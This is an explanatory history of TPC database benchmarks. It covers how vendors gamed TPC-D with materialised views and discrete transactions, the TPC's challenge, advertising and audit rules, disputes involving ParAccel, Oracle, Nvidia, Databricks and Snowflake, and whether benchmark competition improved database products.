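With ten stored answers, the user finishes the whole job about twice as fast, and the score goes up elevenfold. Refreshing the stored answers would slow down the two update functions, but these are only two of the 19 items in the score, so doubling the time for both would lower the score by only 7%.

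As a partial safeguard, the draft specification counts any query that takes less than a thousandth of the longest query's time as taking a thousandth of that time. Oracle's February 1999 score of 121,825 matches its published timings only with this floor applied. Without it, the score would have been about 138,000.

### The results of 1998 and 1999

IBM shipped the feature in version 5.2 of its DB2 database, where it was known as automated summary tables, and Oracle included it in Oracle8i. Oracle's four results on Sun's Enterprise 10000, all with 1,000 gigabytes of data, show the effect on TPC-D:

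| Date of result | Database | Query 5 | Power | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1998 | Oracle 8.0.4 | 1,315.5 s | 8,871 | 3,612 |
| November 1998 | Oracle8i | 71.5 s | 27,024 | 5,740 |
| January 1999 | Oracle8i | 4.3 s | 70,344 | 7,659 |
| February 1999 | Oracle8i | 0.7 s | 121,825 | 10,566 |

Over those ten months, the power score rose 13.7-fold and throughput rose 2.9-fold. Hardware explains little of these increases. The April machine had 64 processors running at 336 MHz, according to Tech Monitor, and the February machine had 64 running at 400 MHz. Loading the database took 27 hours in April, according to the summary on the TPC site, and 47 hours in February. Disk capacity rose from 5.6 to 9.8 times the size of the data.

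The last step is the most revealing because Sun published every timing in both January and February. The power score rose 73% in the three weeks between the two sets of results. Three queries (5, 8 and 14) accounted for nearly all of the increase, although together they saved only 317 seconds. The two update functions saved 1,901 seconds, six times as much, but on their own would have raised the score by 4%.

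A DB2 system that IBM (1999) reported in January had almost twice the power score of one from May 1998 (whose report is also on the TPC site), but 23% less throughput. The newer computer cost about half as much and was slower on ten of the 17 queries. But it took only 1.2 seconds on Query 1, down from 687, and 0.8 seconds on Query 5, down from 427. If Queries 1, 5 and 6 had taken as long as they did in May 1998, the new system's power score would have been about 16,300, below the old system's 19,138.

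### The million-dollar challenge

In November 1998 Microsoft launched SQL Server 7.0 at Comdex, a computer trade fair in Las Vegas. In a speech there, Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive, offered $1 million to anyone who could get SQL Server 7.0 to run TPC-D's Query 5 at even a hundredth of Oracle's speed. Oracle's best time was then 71.5 seconds, so a challenger had just under two hours. Mullins (1999), in *The Database Wars*, dates the formal terms to 23 November. The terms, which Groves (1999) reproduced in an online discussion, required a complete, audited TPC-D run on 1,000 gigabytes, with a full disclosure report.

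The contest strongly favoured Oracle because SQL Server 7.0 had no materialised views. The next day Bergmann (1998), in *Larry Ellison and million bucks!*, pointed out that Oracle8i loaded its data far more slowly than the previous version, and compared materialised views to discrete transactions. Bergmann wrote from Strengur, a company in Reykjavik, but also listed an e-mail address at Informix, one of Oracle's competitors. The post exaggerated in claiming that Oracle had precomputed the answers to all the queries, since Query 9 still took almost ten minutes as late as February. But its load times were correct, and its explanation for Query 5 was essentially right.

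IBM then ran the query in 0.8 seconds on Windows, the only operating system SQL Server ran on. Oracle's published time was 89 times as long, close to the hundredfold gap that Ellison had wanted to demonstrate against Microsoft. *A Benchmark Battle Broadens* (Enterprise Systems Journal, 1999) quotes Al Hilwa, a Gartner analyst who considered the benchmark essentially meaningless because only a handful of installations in the world had any use for such a massive query.

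Oracle closed the challenge on 22 February 1999, citing a lack of responses, according to Rachynski (1999). Three weeks later, Microsoft (1999) announced that it and Hewlett-Packard had solved "the same business problem" on a $600,000 system, compared with Oracle's $10 million one. The query took 1.075 seconds on a server with four processors and 560 disks.

Microsoft's entry was invalid for reasons besides its date. An independent analyst had audited the test, but it was not an official TPC-D run. Microsoft had also used OLAP Services, a separate engine for analysing summarised data, and Tech Monitor noted that the TPC's rules did not allow this. The price comparison was also unfair, because Oracle's machine had run the whole benchmark and Microsoft's figure was for one query.

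Microsoft's objection to the benchmark was sounder. Barry Goffe, its product manager for SQL Server, argued that materialised views were fine for reports known in advance but less useful for the unpredictable questions that TPC-D was supposed to represent. Microsoft's own answer had the same weakness, because it used OLAP Services, which also gets its speed from totals calculated beforehand. Otey (1999) concluded in *All's Fair?* that Oracle had followed the benchmark's rules while subverting its goal, and that Microsoft's reply had not even followed the rules.

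### A useful feature and a useless test

Nobody had been able to name a customer who used discrete transactions, but competitors were hurrying to copy materialised views for their customers, so the views could hardly count as the benchmark specials that TPC-D prohibited. Microsoft was adding them to its next version. Goffe himself said of them in Enterprise Systems Journal's *Materialized Views Bring Queries to New Heights*, "What used to take hours now takes seconds." In the same article, Mike Schiff, an analyst at Current Analysis, called them great for people who knew their queries and no help to people who guessed wrong.

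Shanley (1999), in *TPC Benchmark Status*, reported that everyone who had discussed the technology at the TPC also agreed on its value to users. He defended the more than one hundred existing scores, arguing that every vendor had been free to use the technology. That is a fair answer to a vendor who complains about losing, but it doesn't help a buyer who sees the power score rise 13.7-fold in ten months and wants to know how much faster new questions will run.

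Once a database has stored the answer to Query 5 in advance, the time for that query mostly measures how quickly the database can find a small table. A company that runs the same report every morning benefits from that speed. An analyst with a new question may gain nothing from it, and the company still has to wait through a longer load and buy extra disks. Edelstein (2000), an IBM employee, thought materialised views, which store such answers, were a great feature with practical uses, but no longer considered TPC-D scores a valid basis for comparing vendors.

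The council had no measurements of how many real queries are repeats, so it relied on its members' experience. At its April 1999 meeting, several decision support specialists said that companies do settle on a set of common queries and optimise them, but that the answers then prompt new questions that nobody has prepared for.

### The split into TPC-H and TPC-R

At its February 1999 meeting in Houston, the council decided that TPC-D was being used to represent two kinds of work at once. It proposed a separate test for each, and the members approved the change that spring by the necessary two-thirds majority. The new tests, TPC-H and TPC-R, share a database and a scoring method, which combines single-user and multi-user speeds into one number. They differ mainly in what a vendor may prepare. TPC-R allows stored structures that precompute the answers, while TPC-H forbids them and has stricter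 rules on indexes and on dividing tables into parts.

TPC-R attracted very little interest. By November 1999 only NCR had published a result, according to Enterprise Systems Journal's *Hardware OEMs Release TPC Benchmarks Based on Shiloh* (1999), and the council retired the test at the start of 2005. One likely reason is that a test that permits stored answers to known questions soon has little left to measure. Vendors also had less to gain from a good score on canned reports than on questions that sounded difficult.

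TPC-H survived, but its queries are as public as TPC-D's were. Vendors still know in advance the queries that are supposed to be unforeseen, and only the rules stop them from storing the answers. Shanley acknowledged in his May 1999 report on the end of TPC-D that, given time, vendors can optimise for any fixed set of queries, no matter how complex.

### How TPC-DS tried to prevent a repeat

The council took years to release its next decision support test, TPC-DS. In *The Making of TPC-DS*, Nambiar and Poess presented it as a response to new technology and expected its release within the year. It was still unreleased when Poess, Nambiar and Walrath (2007) analysed its workload in *Why You Should Run TPC-DS*, presented in Vienna. The first version of the specification dates from January 2012.

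TPC-DS makes precomputation harder. It has 99 query templates, which the test program fills in with different values. These varied queries need many more stored tables than TPC-D's 17 did, and the system has to build and refresh all of them. Changing the values offers little protection by itself, as Query 5 showed. The TPC specification also mixes ad hoc questions, regular reports, data mining and OLAP sessions, in which each question follows from the last.

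The designers also split the data into an ad hoc part and a reporting part, and a query's class depends on which part it reads. They limited precomputed results in the ad hoc part and allowed them in the reporting part. One test therefore covers the two kinds of work that the council had separated in 1999, and a vendor with good materialised views gets credit for them only where a customer could plausibly have prepared them. The test also includes loading the data, so work moved from the queries into the load now counts.

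None of this stops a database from saving an answer after the first run. Snowflake, a cloud database vendor, provides the TPC-DS data and queries to its customers and advises anyone who repeats identical queries in a test to switch off its result cache. Otherwise, the second run would mostly measure how long it takes to retrieve a saved answer. Many customers do repeat queries, though, so a cache can be as useful to them as a materialised view. Vendors were still publicly disputing TPC-DS results in 2021.

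## What rules did the TPC adopt against gaming, and how well did they hold?

Between 1990 and 1993 the TPC added four safeguards to its benchmarks: a procedure for challenging results, a policy on advertising, a ban on benchmark specials, and a requirement that results be audited. Each dealt with a problem the council's original rules had left open.

### Challenges and advertising

When the first TPC-A results came out in July 1990, rival vendors read the full disclosure reports and began to complain, but at first there was nobody to hear their complaints. According to Shanley, the TPC had set up its Technical Advisory Board only to give advice, but during 1990 and 1991 it turned the board into something like a court. Any company or member of the public can challenge a published result. The board investigates and makes a recommendation to the full council, which debates the case and votes.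 If the members find a significant violation, the TPC immediately removes the result from its official list.

The board's work also leads to rule changes. The TPC-C revision history lists several amendments from early 1997 that answered numbered board cases. The case numbers run as high as 226, which suggests that vendors brought the board many questions and complaints in its first years.

The board could remove invalid results but had no control over how vendors used valid ones. By the spring of 1991 dozens of companies were running the tests, and some advertised far more than their results showed, a practice known in the trade as "benchmarketing". The Fair Use policy of June 1991 requires anyone who publicises a TPC result to meet standards of fidelity (accuracy), candour (leaving out nothing necessary) and due diligence (care for the integrity of the results). The council can order a company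 to stop or retract an advertisement, and can fine members. Shanley wrote in 1998 that very few companies claimed TPC results they did not have, though he admitted that journalists and users still thought the council too lenient.

### The ban on benchmark specials

The rules had always required vendors to test commercially available software. The dispute over Oracle's discrete transactions showed that a vendor could satisfy this rule and still include a feature it expected nobody to use outside the test. In September 1993 the council passed Clause 0.2, which prohibits anything whose "primary purpose is performance optimization of TPC benchmark results" and which lacks "any corresponding applicability to real-world applications and environments". The ban covers prices as well as technology.

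The TPC still allows new products if they are generally available, relevant to the market the test represents, and likely to be adopted by a significant number of users in that market. The specification lists eight questions for telling a new product from a benchmark special. A feature can be a special without failing all eight. The council decides whether the "clear preponderance" of the evidence as a whole indicates a special, which is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

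The TPC never ruled on discrete transactions, but they make a good trial of the eight questions:

| Sign of a benchmark special | Discrete transactions | Points to a special? |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't generally available, documented and supported | Oracle included the option in version 7 and described it in the manual | No |
| Restrictions limit its use outside the benchmark | One change per block, one database, no reading of its own changes | Yes |
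| It fits poorly into the larger product | It wrote no undo information, so it could make long queries fail | Yes |
| It exploits the limited nature of the test | TPC-A had one short transaction and no long queries | Yes |
| The vendor discourages its use or doesn't promote it | Off by default, but the manual explained how to use it | Unclear |
| It demands uncommon sophistication | Programmers had to know which rows shared a block | Yes |
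| The pricing is unusual | The dispute was not about price | No |
| There is no sign of present or future users | Nobody named a customer who used it in production | Yes |

On this evidence Oracle would probably have lost. Its best hope was the last question, because if a few banks had been running the option in production, the restrictions would have looked like a reasonable trade for speed.

Banning features that have no users does not protect a benchmark from useful features that also ruin it, as materialised views ruined TPC-D.

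### What happens in an audit

Before 1993, the council could remove a result from its list only after the vendor had published and advertised it, by which time competitors had already been harmed. In September and December 1993, the members voted to certify a group of auditors who would have to approve every result before it was published.

Szárnyas (2026), in *Database benchmarks*, describes who does what. Szárnyas works for a database vendor and has long helped to run a similar organisation for graph databases, the Linked Data Benchmark Council (LDBC). Together with the TPC's own rules, his account gives this order:

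1. The test sponsor, usually a vendor, commissions the audit and pays for it.
2. The sponsor runs the test and writes the full disclosure report.
3. The auditor validates the results, and can repeat runs, make additional checks and test whether the data survive a failure.
4. If the auditor approves, the sponsor submits the result to the TPC and may advertise it.
5. Anyone can then read the report and challenge the result.

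One check is for query plans written in advance. A plan is the sequence of steps that the optimiser normally works out for a query. Because TPC-H's 22 queries are public, a vendor could write an ideal plan for each by hand and have the database use it whenever it recognised the query. To prevent this, the auditor can garble the table and column names. In Szárnyas's example, the table `lineitem` becomes `db_bGluZWl0ZW0K` and the column `l_returnflag` becomes `t_yZXR1cm5mbGFn`. A database that recognises queries by those names can then no longer match them to its prepared plans, while an optimiser that works out its own plans is unaffected because it uses the structure of the query and statistics about the data.

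This defeats the simplest form of cheating. The garbled query still has the same shape, though, and in the example it also keeps the date 1998-12-01 and the names of the output columns, so a vendor could use those to recognise it. Renaming also doesn't stop engineers from spending years improving their optimiser specifically for these 22 queries, which is legal.

Audits are slow, and few people are qualified to do them. LDBC copied the TPC's procedure, and Szárnyas says that its audits usually take three to four months, partly because some sponsors haven't read the specification properly before they start. In 2010 Barry Zane, the chief technology officer of the database company ParAccel, believed that the TPC had certified only four auditing firms. François Raab, who audited a record for Databricks in 2021, had also been the technical editor of the TPC-C standard. Few people could know the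 rules better, but buyers have to trust a very small group of auditors whose fees the vendors pay.

### ParAccel's withdrawn record

In June 2009 ParAccel published a TPC-H result on 30 terabytes of data, a size that only Oracle had attempted before. IT Market Strategy's *ParAccel Rocks the TPC-H* (2009) reported that ParAccel's system ran the queries seven times as fast as Oracle's two-year-old system and had 16 times better price/performance. A certified auditor had approved the result.

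Curt Monash, an industry analyst, attacked ParAccel's result the same day in DBMS2's *The TPC-H benchmark is a blight upon the industry*. ParAccel had used 43 Sun servers with a total of 961 terabytes of disk, or 32 terabytes for each terabyte of data. Monash wrote that real analytical databases with good compression often need less disk than the data's original size. He also suspected the test had run almost entirely in memory.

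Richard Gostanian, who had worked on the test, replied in the comments, though he said that he worked for Sun only when Monash asked. He wrote that the database needed about 20 terabytes, with 10 for the compressed data and 10 for a second copy for safety. ParAccel wanted many disks reading at once, and the servers that gave the best value happened to come with 961 terabytes. His argument about memory was even more convincing. The servers had about 2.7 terabytes of memory, most of it in use for other purposes, and fitting the whole database into the rest would have required compression of 100 to 1, while ParAccel achieved about 3 to 1. Monash thanked him for the clarification on memory but still thought the configuration ludicrous.

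Others read the 82-page disclosure report. In DBMS Musings' *ParAccel and their puzzling TPC-H results* (2009), the database researcher Daniel Abadi calculated that a product like ParAccel's should finish Query 1 in about 40 seconds, but found a reported average of 275 seconds. Readers pointed out that the 275-second average came from the test with ten simultaneous query streams, and Abadi conceded that the single-user time of 51.4 seconds was the better comparison.

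By 24 September the result was no longer on the TPC's list. A competitor had challenged it, and the council had found a violation. Abadi could find no public statement of which rules ParAccel had broken. In a comment on Monash (2010), *There sure seem to be a lot of inaccuracies on ParAccel’s website*, Zane wrote that TPC proceedings were confidential to members and that he could give no details. He said that ParAccel could have repeated the test within the rules at the same speed, but that Oracle was about to buy Sun and the equipment was no longer available. Monash asked why ParAccel, which boasted that its software needed little tuning, couldn't use another company's machines. Zane replied that publishing a result required a hardware sponsor, and that few hardware makers wanted to anger the big database companies.

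The only stated reason for the withdrawal is therefore that the result broke the rules. There is no evidence that the council objected to the empty disks, which were common in TPC-H systems. The TPC's status report for November 2009 does not mention ParAccel. It does record that the council clarified TPC-H's wording on redundant data at its 17 September meeting, a week before Abadi noticed the removal, but the timing may be a coincidence.

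The council had been more open in 2000, when it disqualified Microsoft's clustered TPC-C record. Its chairman explained what was wrong with that result and withheld only the challenger's name, as Linux Today's *TPC benchmarking group withdraws Microsoft SQL rating* reported. With ParAccel, a buyer could not tell whether the fault had changed the speed a lot or not at all.

ParAccel still benefited from the record for about three months. Its home page called it the "CERTIFIED" price-performance leader, and kept the claim up after the result no longer stood. DBMS2's *Facts and rumors* (2009) noted on 30 September that the claim was finally gone. In April 2010 ParAccel set another record, this time at 1 terabyte and with the software company VMware as its partner, according to IT Market Strategy's *New TPC-H Record* (2010).

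### Oracle's early advertisement

On 27 August 2009 Oracle began advertising in The Wall Street Journal and The Economist that "Sun + Oracle is Faster" than a TPC-C result IBM had published, and promised proof on 14 October. IBM complained, according to iTnews' *Oracle fined $11,500 over misleading ads*. The TPC's press release of 29 September, *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation* (2009), explained that every claim must rest on public, official results, and that Oracle had none when the advertisement ran. The council ordered Oracle to stop the advertisement and fined the company. eWeek's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* (2009) gives the fine as $10,000.

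The result appeared less than two weeks later. *7,717,511 tpmC* (2009), a blog post named after the score, reported that it put Sun and Oracle at the top of the TPC-C ranking with nine racks of equipment, compared with 76 for the best IBM system. So Oracle had been right about the speed, but it had broken the rule by advertising the claim for a month before anyone could check it.

A $10,000 fine is trivial compared with the hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars that Shanley says companies spend running the tests. The publicity was probably a worse punishment. Michael Majdalany, the TPC's spokesman, told eWeek that the council had fined Oracle and other companies before but had never announced the fines. Outsiders therefore couldn't know how often vendors broke the policy during its first 18 years.

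The policy also applies only when somebody uses the TPC's name. When Oracle advertised its Exadata machines as "20x Faster" in 2012, IBM complained to the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own regulator. The division recommended that Oracle discontinue the claims, and Oracle agreed but said it would appeal, according to the division's *NAD Finds Oracle Took Necessary Action in Discontinuing Comparative Performance Claims* (2012).

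Enforcement can also be slow. In June 2020 the chip maker Nvidia announced that its computers had "shattered" the records for TPCx-BB, a TPC test for big data, and had run the smaller version 37 times as fast as the previous best. The TPC waited until January 2021 to accuse Nvidia publicly of altering the test and never submitting the results. BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021) reports that Nvidia denied wrongdoing and said it was working with the TPC on an official submission.

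### Databricks and Snowflake

Databricks and Snowflake both rent out cloud databases for analysis. On 2 November 2021 Databricks (2021) published an audited TPC-DS score of 32,941,245 queries per hour on 100 terabytes, 2.2 times the previous record, which Alibaba Cloud had set in 2019. The system consisted of 257 rented machines and cost $5.2 million over three years.

The score combines four measurements. One is the power run, in which a single user runs all 99 queries. The others are the time for four simultaneous users, the time for updating the data and the time for loading it. With each time in hours and weighted as the TPC prescribes, the published figures give

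100,000 × 396 ÷ (3.92 × 5.37 × 1.12 × 0.088)^¼ ≈ 33 million,

where 100,000 is the size in gigabytes and 396 is the number of queries that the four users run. The timed work took one night in August, and the result came out eleven weeks later.

Nobody seriously disputed this record. The quarrel was over a second claim that Databricks made on the same day, which was not part of the audited result. Databricks announced that, in a comparison by researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, its product was 2.7 times as fast as Snowflake's, with 12 times better price/performance, according to BigDATAwire's *Databricks SQL Now GA Bringing Traditional BI to the Lakehouse* (2021).

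Ten days later Snowflake's *Industry Benchmarks and Competing with Integrity* (2021) called it a "marketing stunt" and gave different numbers for the power run:

| Power run on 100 terabytes | Time | Cost of the run | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | 3,528 s | $275 | Databricks, audited; Snowflake worked out the cost |
| Snowflake, as Databricks reported it | More than twice Snowflake's own time | $1,791 | Barcelona Supercomputing Center, unaudited |
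| Snowflake, standard size | 3,760 s | $267 | Snowflake, unaudited |
| Snowflake, larger size in preview | 2,597 s | Not given | Snowflake, unaudited |

Snowflake said that the two products cost about the same to run and that Databricks was 6% faster on more powerful hardware. Part of the difference in cost arose because Snowflake used its cheapest edition, which it said was all the test needed. Snowflake invited anyone to repeat the run, which took a few mouse clicks, about an hour and a few hundred dollars.

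Databricks answered that Snowflake had not started from the raw data that the TPC's program generates. In *And The Winner Of The Cloud Data Warehouse Benchmark War Is…Nobody*, Mark Cusack of Yellowbrick, a competitor of both companies, summarises the argument as a claim that Snowflake had run the queries on data it had already tuned. Snowflake confirms in its instructions that the test used a ready-made sample database. It presents this as a convenience, since customers need not pay to load or store the data, but doesn't say there how it had arranged the data.

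This objection is serious because sorting the data to suit the queries takes time, which counts as part of the load in an official test, and Snowflake's timings excluded the load. Snowflake also reported the better of two successive runs, though it said a second run gained only about 5%. It complained in turn that the figures Databricks had published for it were neither transparent nor reproducible. Anyone could have tested the objection about sorting by loading the raw data into Snowflake and rerunning the queries, and an audited Snowflake result would have answered it completely. Snowflake said it would not publish synthetic industry benchmarks.

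The audit produced one number that both companies accepted, since Snowflake used Databricks' 3,528 seconds as its own point of comparison. It could not settle which product was faster, because only Databricks had taken the test. Even the audited report has a disclaimer in which Databricks declines to guarantee that customers will see the same performance or that comparisons will be unbiased.

Databricks changed its terms of service that week to let competitors publish benchmarks of its product, and Snowflake then made a similar change to its own policy.

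### Can vendors police one another?

Monash thought the arrangement was hopeless. Discussing ParAccel's result, he wrote that the TPC was one of many places where industry-controlled regulation had failed. Vendors write the tests, pay the auditors and vote on the challenges. Szárnyas lists, among the reasons companies join LDBC, a wish to prevent changes to the tests that would put them at a disadvantage.

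The best argument for letting vendors police each other is that a competitor losing sales to a benchmark result has a strong reason to read its disclosure report closely. A competitor had ParAccel's result removed after an auditor had passed it, and IBM reported Oracle. An independent regulator would need engineers who understood every product, and those engineers mostly work for the vendors. One of Monash's readers said that without industry benchmarks, customers would have only each vendor's own benchmarks.

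Rivalry works well against a practice that only one company uses, but much less well against habits that competitors share. Some of the clustered results that left the list after Microsoft's in 2000 had stood for four years without a successful challenge. Gostanian pointed out that the disks in an IBM system from 2007 were 80% empty too, so a vendor who objected to ParAccel's empty disks would have had to defend its own. The large discounts in the TPC-C price lists also lasted for years, even though every competitor could see them. Buyers, rather than vendors, had a reason to object to such habits, but they couldn't vote unless they joined the council.

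Confidentiality makes this worse. Customers often can't learn why a result failed, although rivals inside the TPC can. An old TPC page of withdrawn TPC-D results covers only the previous four months, so a buyer who looked later would not have learned from it that a result had ever existed. Secrecy may encourage members to bring challenges against companies that are also their business partners, but it also means outsiders can't tell how many violations the TPC has caught, let alone how many it has missed.

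### How many results do vendors publish now?

In the early 1990s these rules mattered to almost the whole industry because the tests were so popular. Vendors published about 300 TPC-A results, and 33 companies were taking part in TPC benchmarks by mid-1994. In the year before ParAccel's record of June 2009, vendors published ten TPC-H results. According to Szárnyas, the TPC-DS workload was released in 2011 but had no audited result until 2018.

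The TPC's main database benchmarks now have very few results. TPC-C had five active results in September 2026. A TPC list from June 2024 has two results for TPC-DS at 100 terabytes, the Databricks record and the Alibaba Cloud record it beat. According to SiliconANGLE's *Databricks claims warehouse supremacy with benchmark test* (2021), most of the large cloud databases had never published a TPC-DS result when Databricks set its record. The TPC still has about 21 members, compared with 24 full members in 2009.

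Cost is one reason vendors stay out of the contest. The pricing rules also fit cloud services badly, since they require a three-year price with round-the-clock support for products that customers often rent by the second. Snowflake gave a third reason in 2021, when it explained why it stayed out. Its founders had been through the benchmark wars twenty years earlier and recalled engineers adding special settings to gain a fraction of a percent, which made the products more complicated and did little for customers.

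Vendors still compare speeds, but they increasingly use tests with fewer safeguards. ClickBench, designed and maintained by the database company ClickHouse, has entries for more than 75 systems. It uses a fixed dataset and 43 fixed queries, and places few restrictions on how vendors run them. A fast system finishes in under 20 minutes, and anyone can submit results online. These terms explain its popularity, but the test lacks the scaling and varied queries that the TPC had introduced to make gaming harder.

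Snowflake has since returned to publishing benchmark figures. Its *Why Real Workload Performance is the Metric that Matters* disputes a TPC-H comparison in which Databricks listed Snowflake's product as failing to run on 1 terabyte of data. Snowflake ran the queries itself and reported 28.2 seconds, compared with the 71 seconds Databricks had published for its own new system, Reyden.

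## Did competing on TPC scores make databases better?

The first TPC-A result, in July 1990, was 33 tps. The highest on record is 3,692 tps, about 111 times as much, and vendors got there within roughly five years, since the council retired the test in 1995. The cost per tps fell much less, from $25,500 for the first system to $4,873 for the fastest. Shanley, who gives these figures in the TPC's own history, asked whether real transaction systems had sped up by the same factor, and answered that they had not. He named four causes of the increase:

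1. Companies ran the first tests for bragging rights, on badly tuned systems.
2. Hardware and software really did get faster.
3. Vendors fixed performance bugs that the benchmark had exposed.
4. Vendors learned from one another how best to run the test.

Customers benefit from faster products and fixed bugs, but not from a poor starting score or from a vendor's skill at running the test. Shanley did not say how much each cause contributed, and nobody seems to have measured it since.

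The published figures do allow a partial breakdown. Multiplying each score by its cost per tps gives a price of about $840,000 for the first system and $18 million for the fastest. So the record system cost 21 times as much, and each dollar bought about five times the speed. Getting a database to make good use of an $18 million machine is a real achievement, because extra processors often get in each other's way. But a customer with a fixed budget got only the improvement per dollar, part of which came from cheaper hardware. (Fivefold is probably too low for that improvement, because the fastest systems are rarely the best value. Gray and Levine put the cost at roughly $500 per tps by 1995.)

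The starting score was also unusually low. Tandem had run DebitCredit at 208 tps in 1987, and according to Gray and Levine several databases had reached 1,000 tps by early 1990. Those runs followed different rules, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the industry could clearly do better than 33 tps. Measured from 1,000 tps, the increase is less than fourfold. TPC-B started a year later at 103 tps and peaked at 2,025, a 19-fold rise. DeWitt and Levine write that vendors had reached 10,000 tps on TPC-B by 1995, but this is five times the maximum in Shanley's history.

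### Improvements that customers could use

Stored procedures are the clearest example of a feature that helped in the benchmark and outside it. Without them, a program running the bank transaction sends the database one statement at a time and waits for each reply. DeWitt and Levine count four such round trips. Any rows the transaction has already changed stay locked while it waits, which holds up other users. With a stored procedure, the database stores the whole sequence, so the program sends one message with the teller, account and amount, and gets one reply.

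Sybase introduced stored procedures, which gave it a significant speed advantage until its competitors added them too. Customers could use them for almost any short, repetitive transaction, without the restrictions of Oracle's discrete transactions. The benchmark quantified Sybase's lead, which made it hard for the other vendors to ignore.

The tests of the ACID guarantees had a different benefit. To demonstrate durability, a vendor has to make part of the system fail during a run, restart it, and show that every completed transaction is still there. DeWitt and Levine write that these tests uncovered "countless recovery bugs", even in mature products. They don't list any, but Levine represented Tandem at the TPC for years and was in a good position to know. A recovery bug can lose a customer's data, so fixing one may be worth more than a better score.

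Competition also put pressure on the test's correctness requirements. After TPC-C came out, one vendor repeatedly asked the council to lower the required isolation level from "repeatable read" to "read committed". Under repeatable read, a transaction that reads the same row twice gets the same value both times. Under read committed, another user may change the row between the two reads, which saves the database work but can produce wrong results. In 1993 Jim Gray cancelled his other plans and flew to San Diego to argue against the change, and he won. Without somebody of his standing there, the council might have accepted it.

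The best account from inside a vendor comes from Serge Rielau, a developer of IBM's DB2 database, in a comment on Software Memories' *Historical significance of TPC benchmarks* (2009). Oracle had been running advertisements that taunted IBM over its scores. Rielau supposed that some executive eventually had enough, and a flurry of work followed that produced DB2 version 8.1.4. He conceded that IBM's executives had paid for all its new features in order to win TPC-C. But developers, he wrote, hate throwaway code, and they used the money for things they thought would improve the product. His examples were:

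- a rewrite of the logger for very high speed
- a new way of writing changed data from memory to disk in the background
- his own project, the "unification of queries and updates", which lets a program change rows and read the results in one statement.

All three are useful well beyond TPC-C's simulated wholesaler. Rielau linked the release to IBM's passing 700,000, 1 million and later 6 million tpmC, but software wasn't the only cause. The Register's *IBM, Moore's Law and the POWER 5 chip* (2004) reports that IBM used new POWER5 hardware to score more than 3 million tpmC, up from the previous record of 1.2 million.

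Monash, who wrote the post, agreed that TPC-A and TPC-B had spurred product development. In the 1990s he had told vendors to improve their TPC scores or face a severe competitive disadvantage. He was much less impressed with TPC-H and knew of little development work done for it that had mattered in practice.

### Choke points in TPC-H

Database researchers have a higher opinion of TPC-H. In *TPC-H Analyzed*, Boncz, Neumann and Erling identified 28 "choke points" in its 22 queries, meaning technical difficulties that limit a database's performance until its engineers solve them. They fall into six groups: adding up data, joining tables, finding data on disk, calculating expressions, handling queries nested inside other queries, and running work in parallel. According to a slide presentation of the paper on the TPC site, a well-chosen choke point is one that most existing systems handle badly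 and that occurs in real workloads or is likely to soon.

One choke point concerns joins in which most rows have no partner. Query 2 looks for the cheapest supplier of parts of a certain size and type. The database has to match a long table of suppliers' prices against a short list of suitable parts, and nearly all the lookups fail. A Bloom filter makes failure cheap:

1. The database builds the list of suitable parts. For each one, it also switches on a few bits in a small array, at positions calculated from the part number.
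2. For each row in the price table, it calculates the same positions and checks the bits.
3. If any of those bits is off, the part can't be on the list, and the database discards the row immediately.
4. If they are all on, it looks the part up properly, because other parts may have switched on the same bits by chance.

In the VectorWise database, this made the join six times as fast and the whole query twice as fast. VectorWise creates the filter automatically whenever it detects that a join is finding few matches, so the technique isn't limited to Query 2.

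The other example, Query 17, gives a far larger gain. It looks for unusually small orders, those well below the average quantity for the same part. The obvious method recalculates the part's average for every order line. A better optimiser turns the nested query into an ordinary join, so the database computes each average once. It also restricts the averages to the brand and packaging the user asked about, and reads the relevant order lines once for both halves of the query. Together, these changes made the query 500 times as fast in HyPer, a research database.

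The 500-fold speedup depends as much on how slow the naive plan is as on how fast the good one is. Customers gain nothing if their database already avoids the repetition or if they never write nested queries. For analysts who do write them, the better plan can cut an overnight job to a minute or two.

Boncz and colleagues also give TPC-H some credit for the rise of column stores, which store each column of a table separately so that a query reads only the columns it needs. These databases held the top scores for both clusters and single servers from 2010 to 2013. TPC-H suits them especially well because two comment columns that the queries seldom read make up about half of its data by volume. But most analytical queries use only some of a table's columns, and column storage doesn't require an administrator to guess what users will ask.

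### How much came from software?

Szárnyas shows analytical benchmark scores rising about 1,000-fold between 2001 and 2020, or 41% a year, but the apparent growth depends a lot on which results one compares. Bekker (2001) reports in *Linux Cluster Beats W2K System in TPC-H Benchmark* that the 100-gigabyte record in May 2001 was 2,733 queries per hour, on four servers with four processors each. The only 100-gigabyte result on the current list, from 2021, is just 16 times as high. Vendors had moved on to larger databases, and the council discourages comparisons between sizes.

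There are enough results at 1,000 gigabytes for a rough history. The scores come from lists by TPC (2004) and TPC (2026), and from Structured Data's *Oracle and HP Take Back #1 Spot for 1TB TPC-H Benchmark* (2009). Except in the first row, each price is the score multiplied by the published price/performance.

| Date | Hardware | Database | Queries per hour | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
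| Listed January 2004 | One HP server, 8 processors | SQL Server 2000 | 3,385 | $199,000 |
| June 2009 | 64 HP servers, 128 processors | Oracle | 1,166,976 | $6.3 million |
| July 2019 | Cluster of HPE servers | Exasol 6.2 | 6,145,628 | $310,000 |
| October 2025 | One HPE server | SQL Server 2022 | 1,531,016 | $295,000 |
| June 2026 | One Dell server | Exasol 2025.2.1 | 5,489,326 | $137,000 |

The rules changed over these years, so the ratios are approximate. A single server running SQL Server was about 450 times as fast in 2025 as its predecessor on the 2004 list, for one and a half times the price. It also beat the 64 servers of 2009. Oracle's jump in 2009 needs particular care because, although the new score was more than nine times that of an earlier HP and Oracle system, the new system also cost two and a half times as much.

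The last two rows suggest that the choice of database still matters a great deal. Exasol, a column store, was 3.6 times as fast as SQL Server on a system that cost less than half as much. The servers differed, so the software may not account for the whole difference. Upgrading to a new version of the same product makes much less difference. At 3,000 gigabytes, HPE tested SQL Server 2022 and SQL Server 2025 on the same server model with the same type of processor, and the newer version scored 8% higher.

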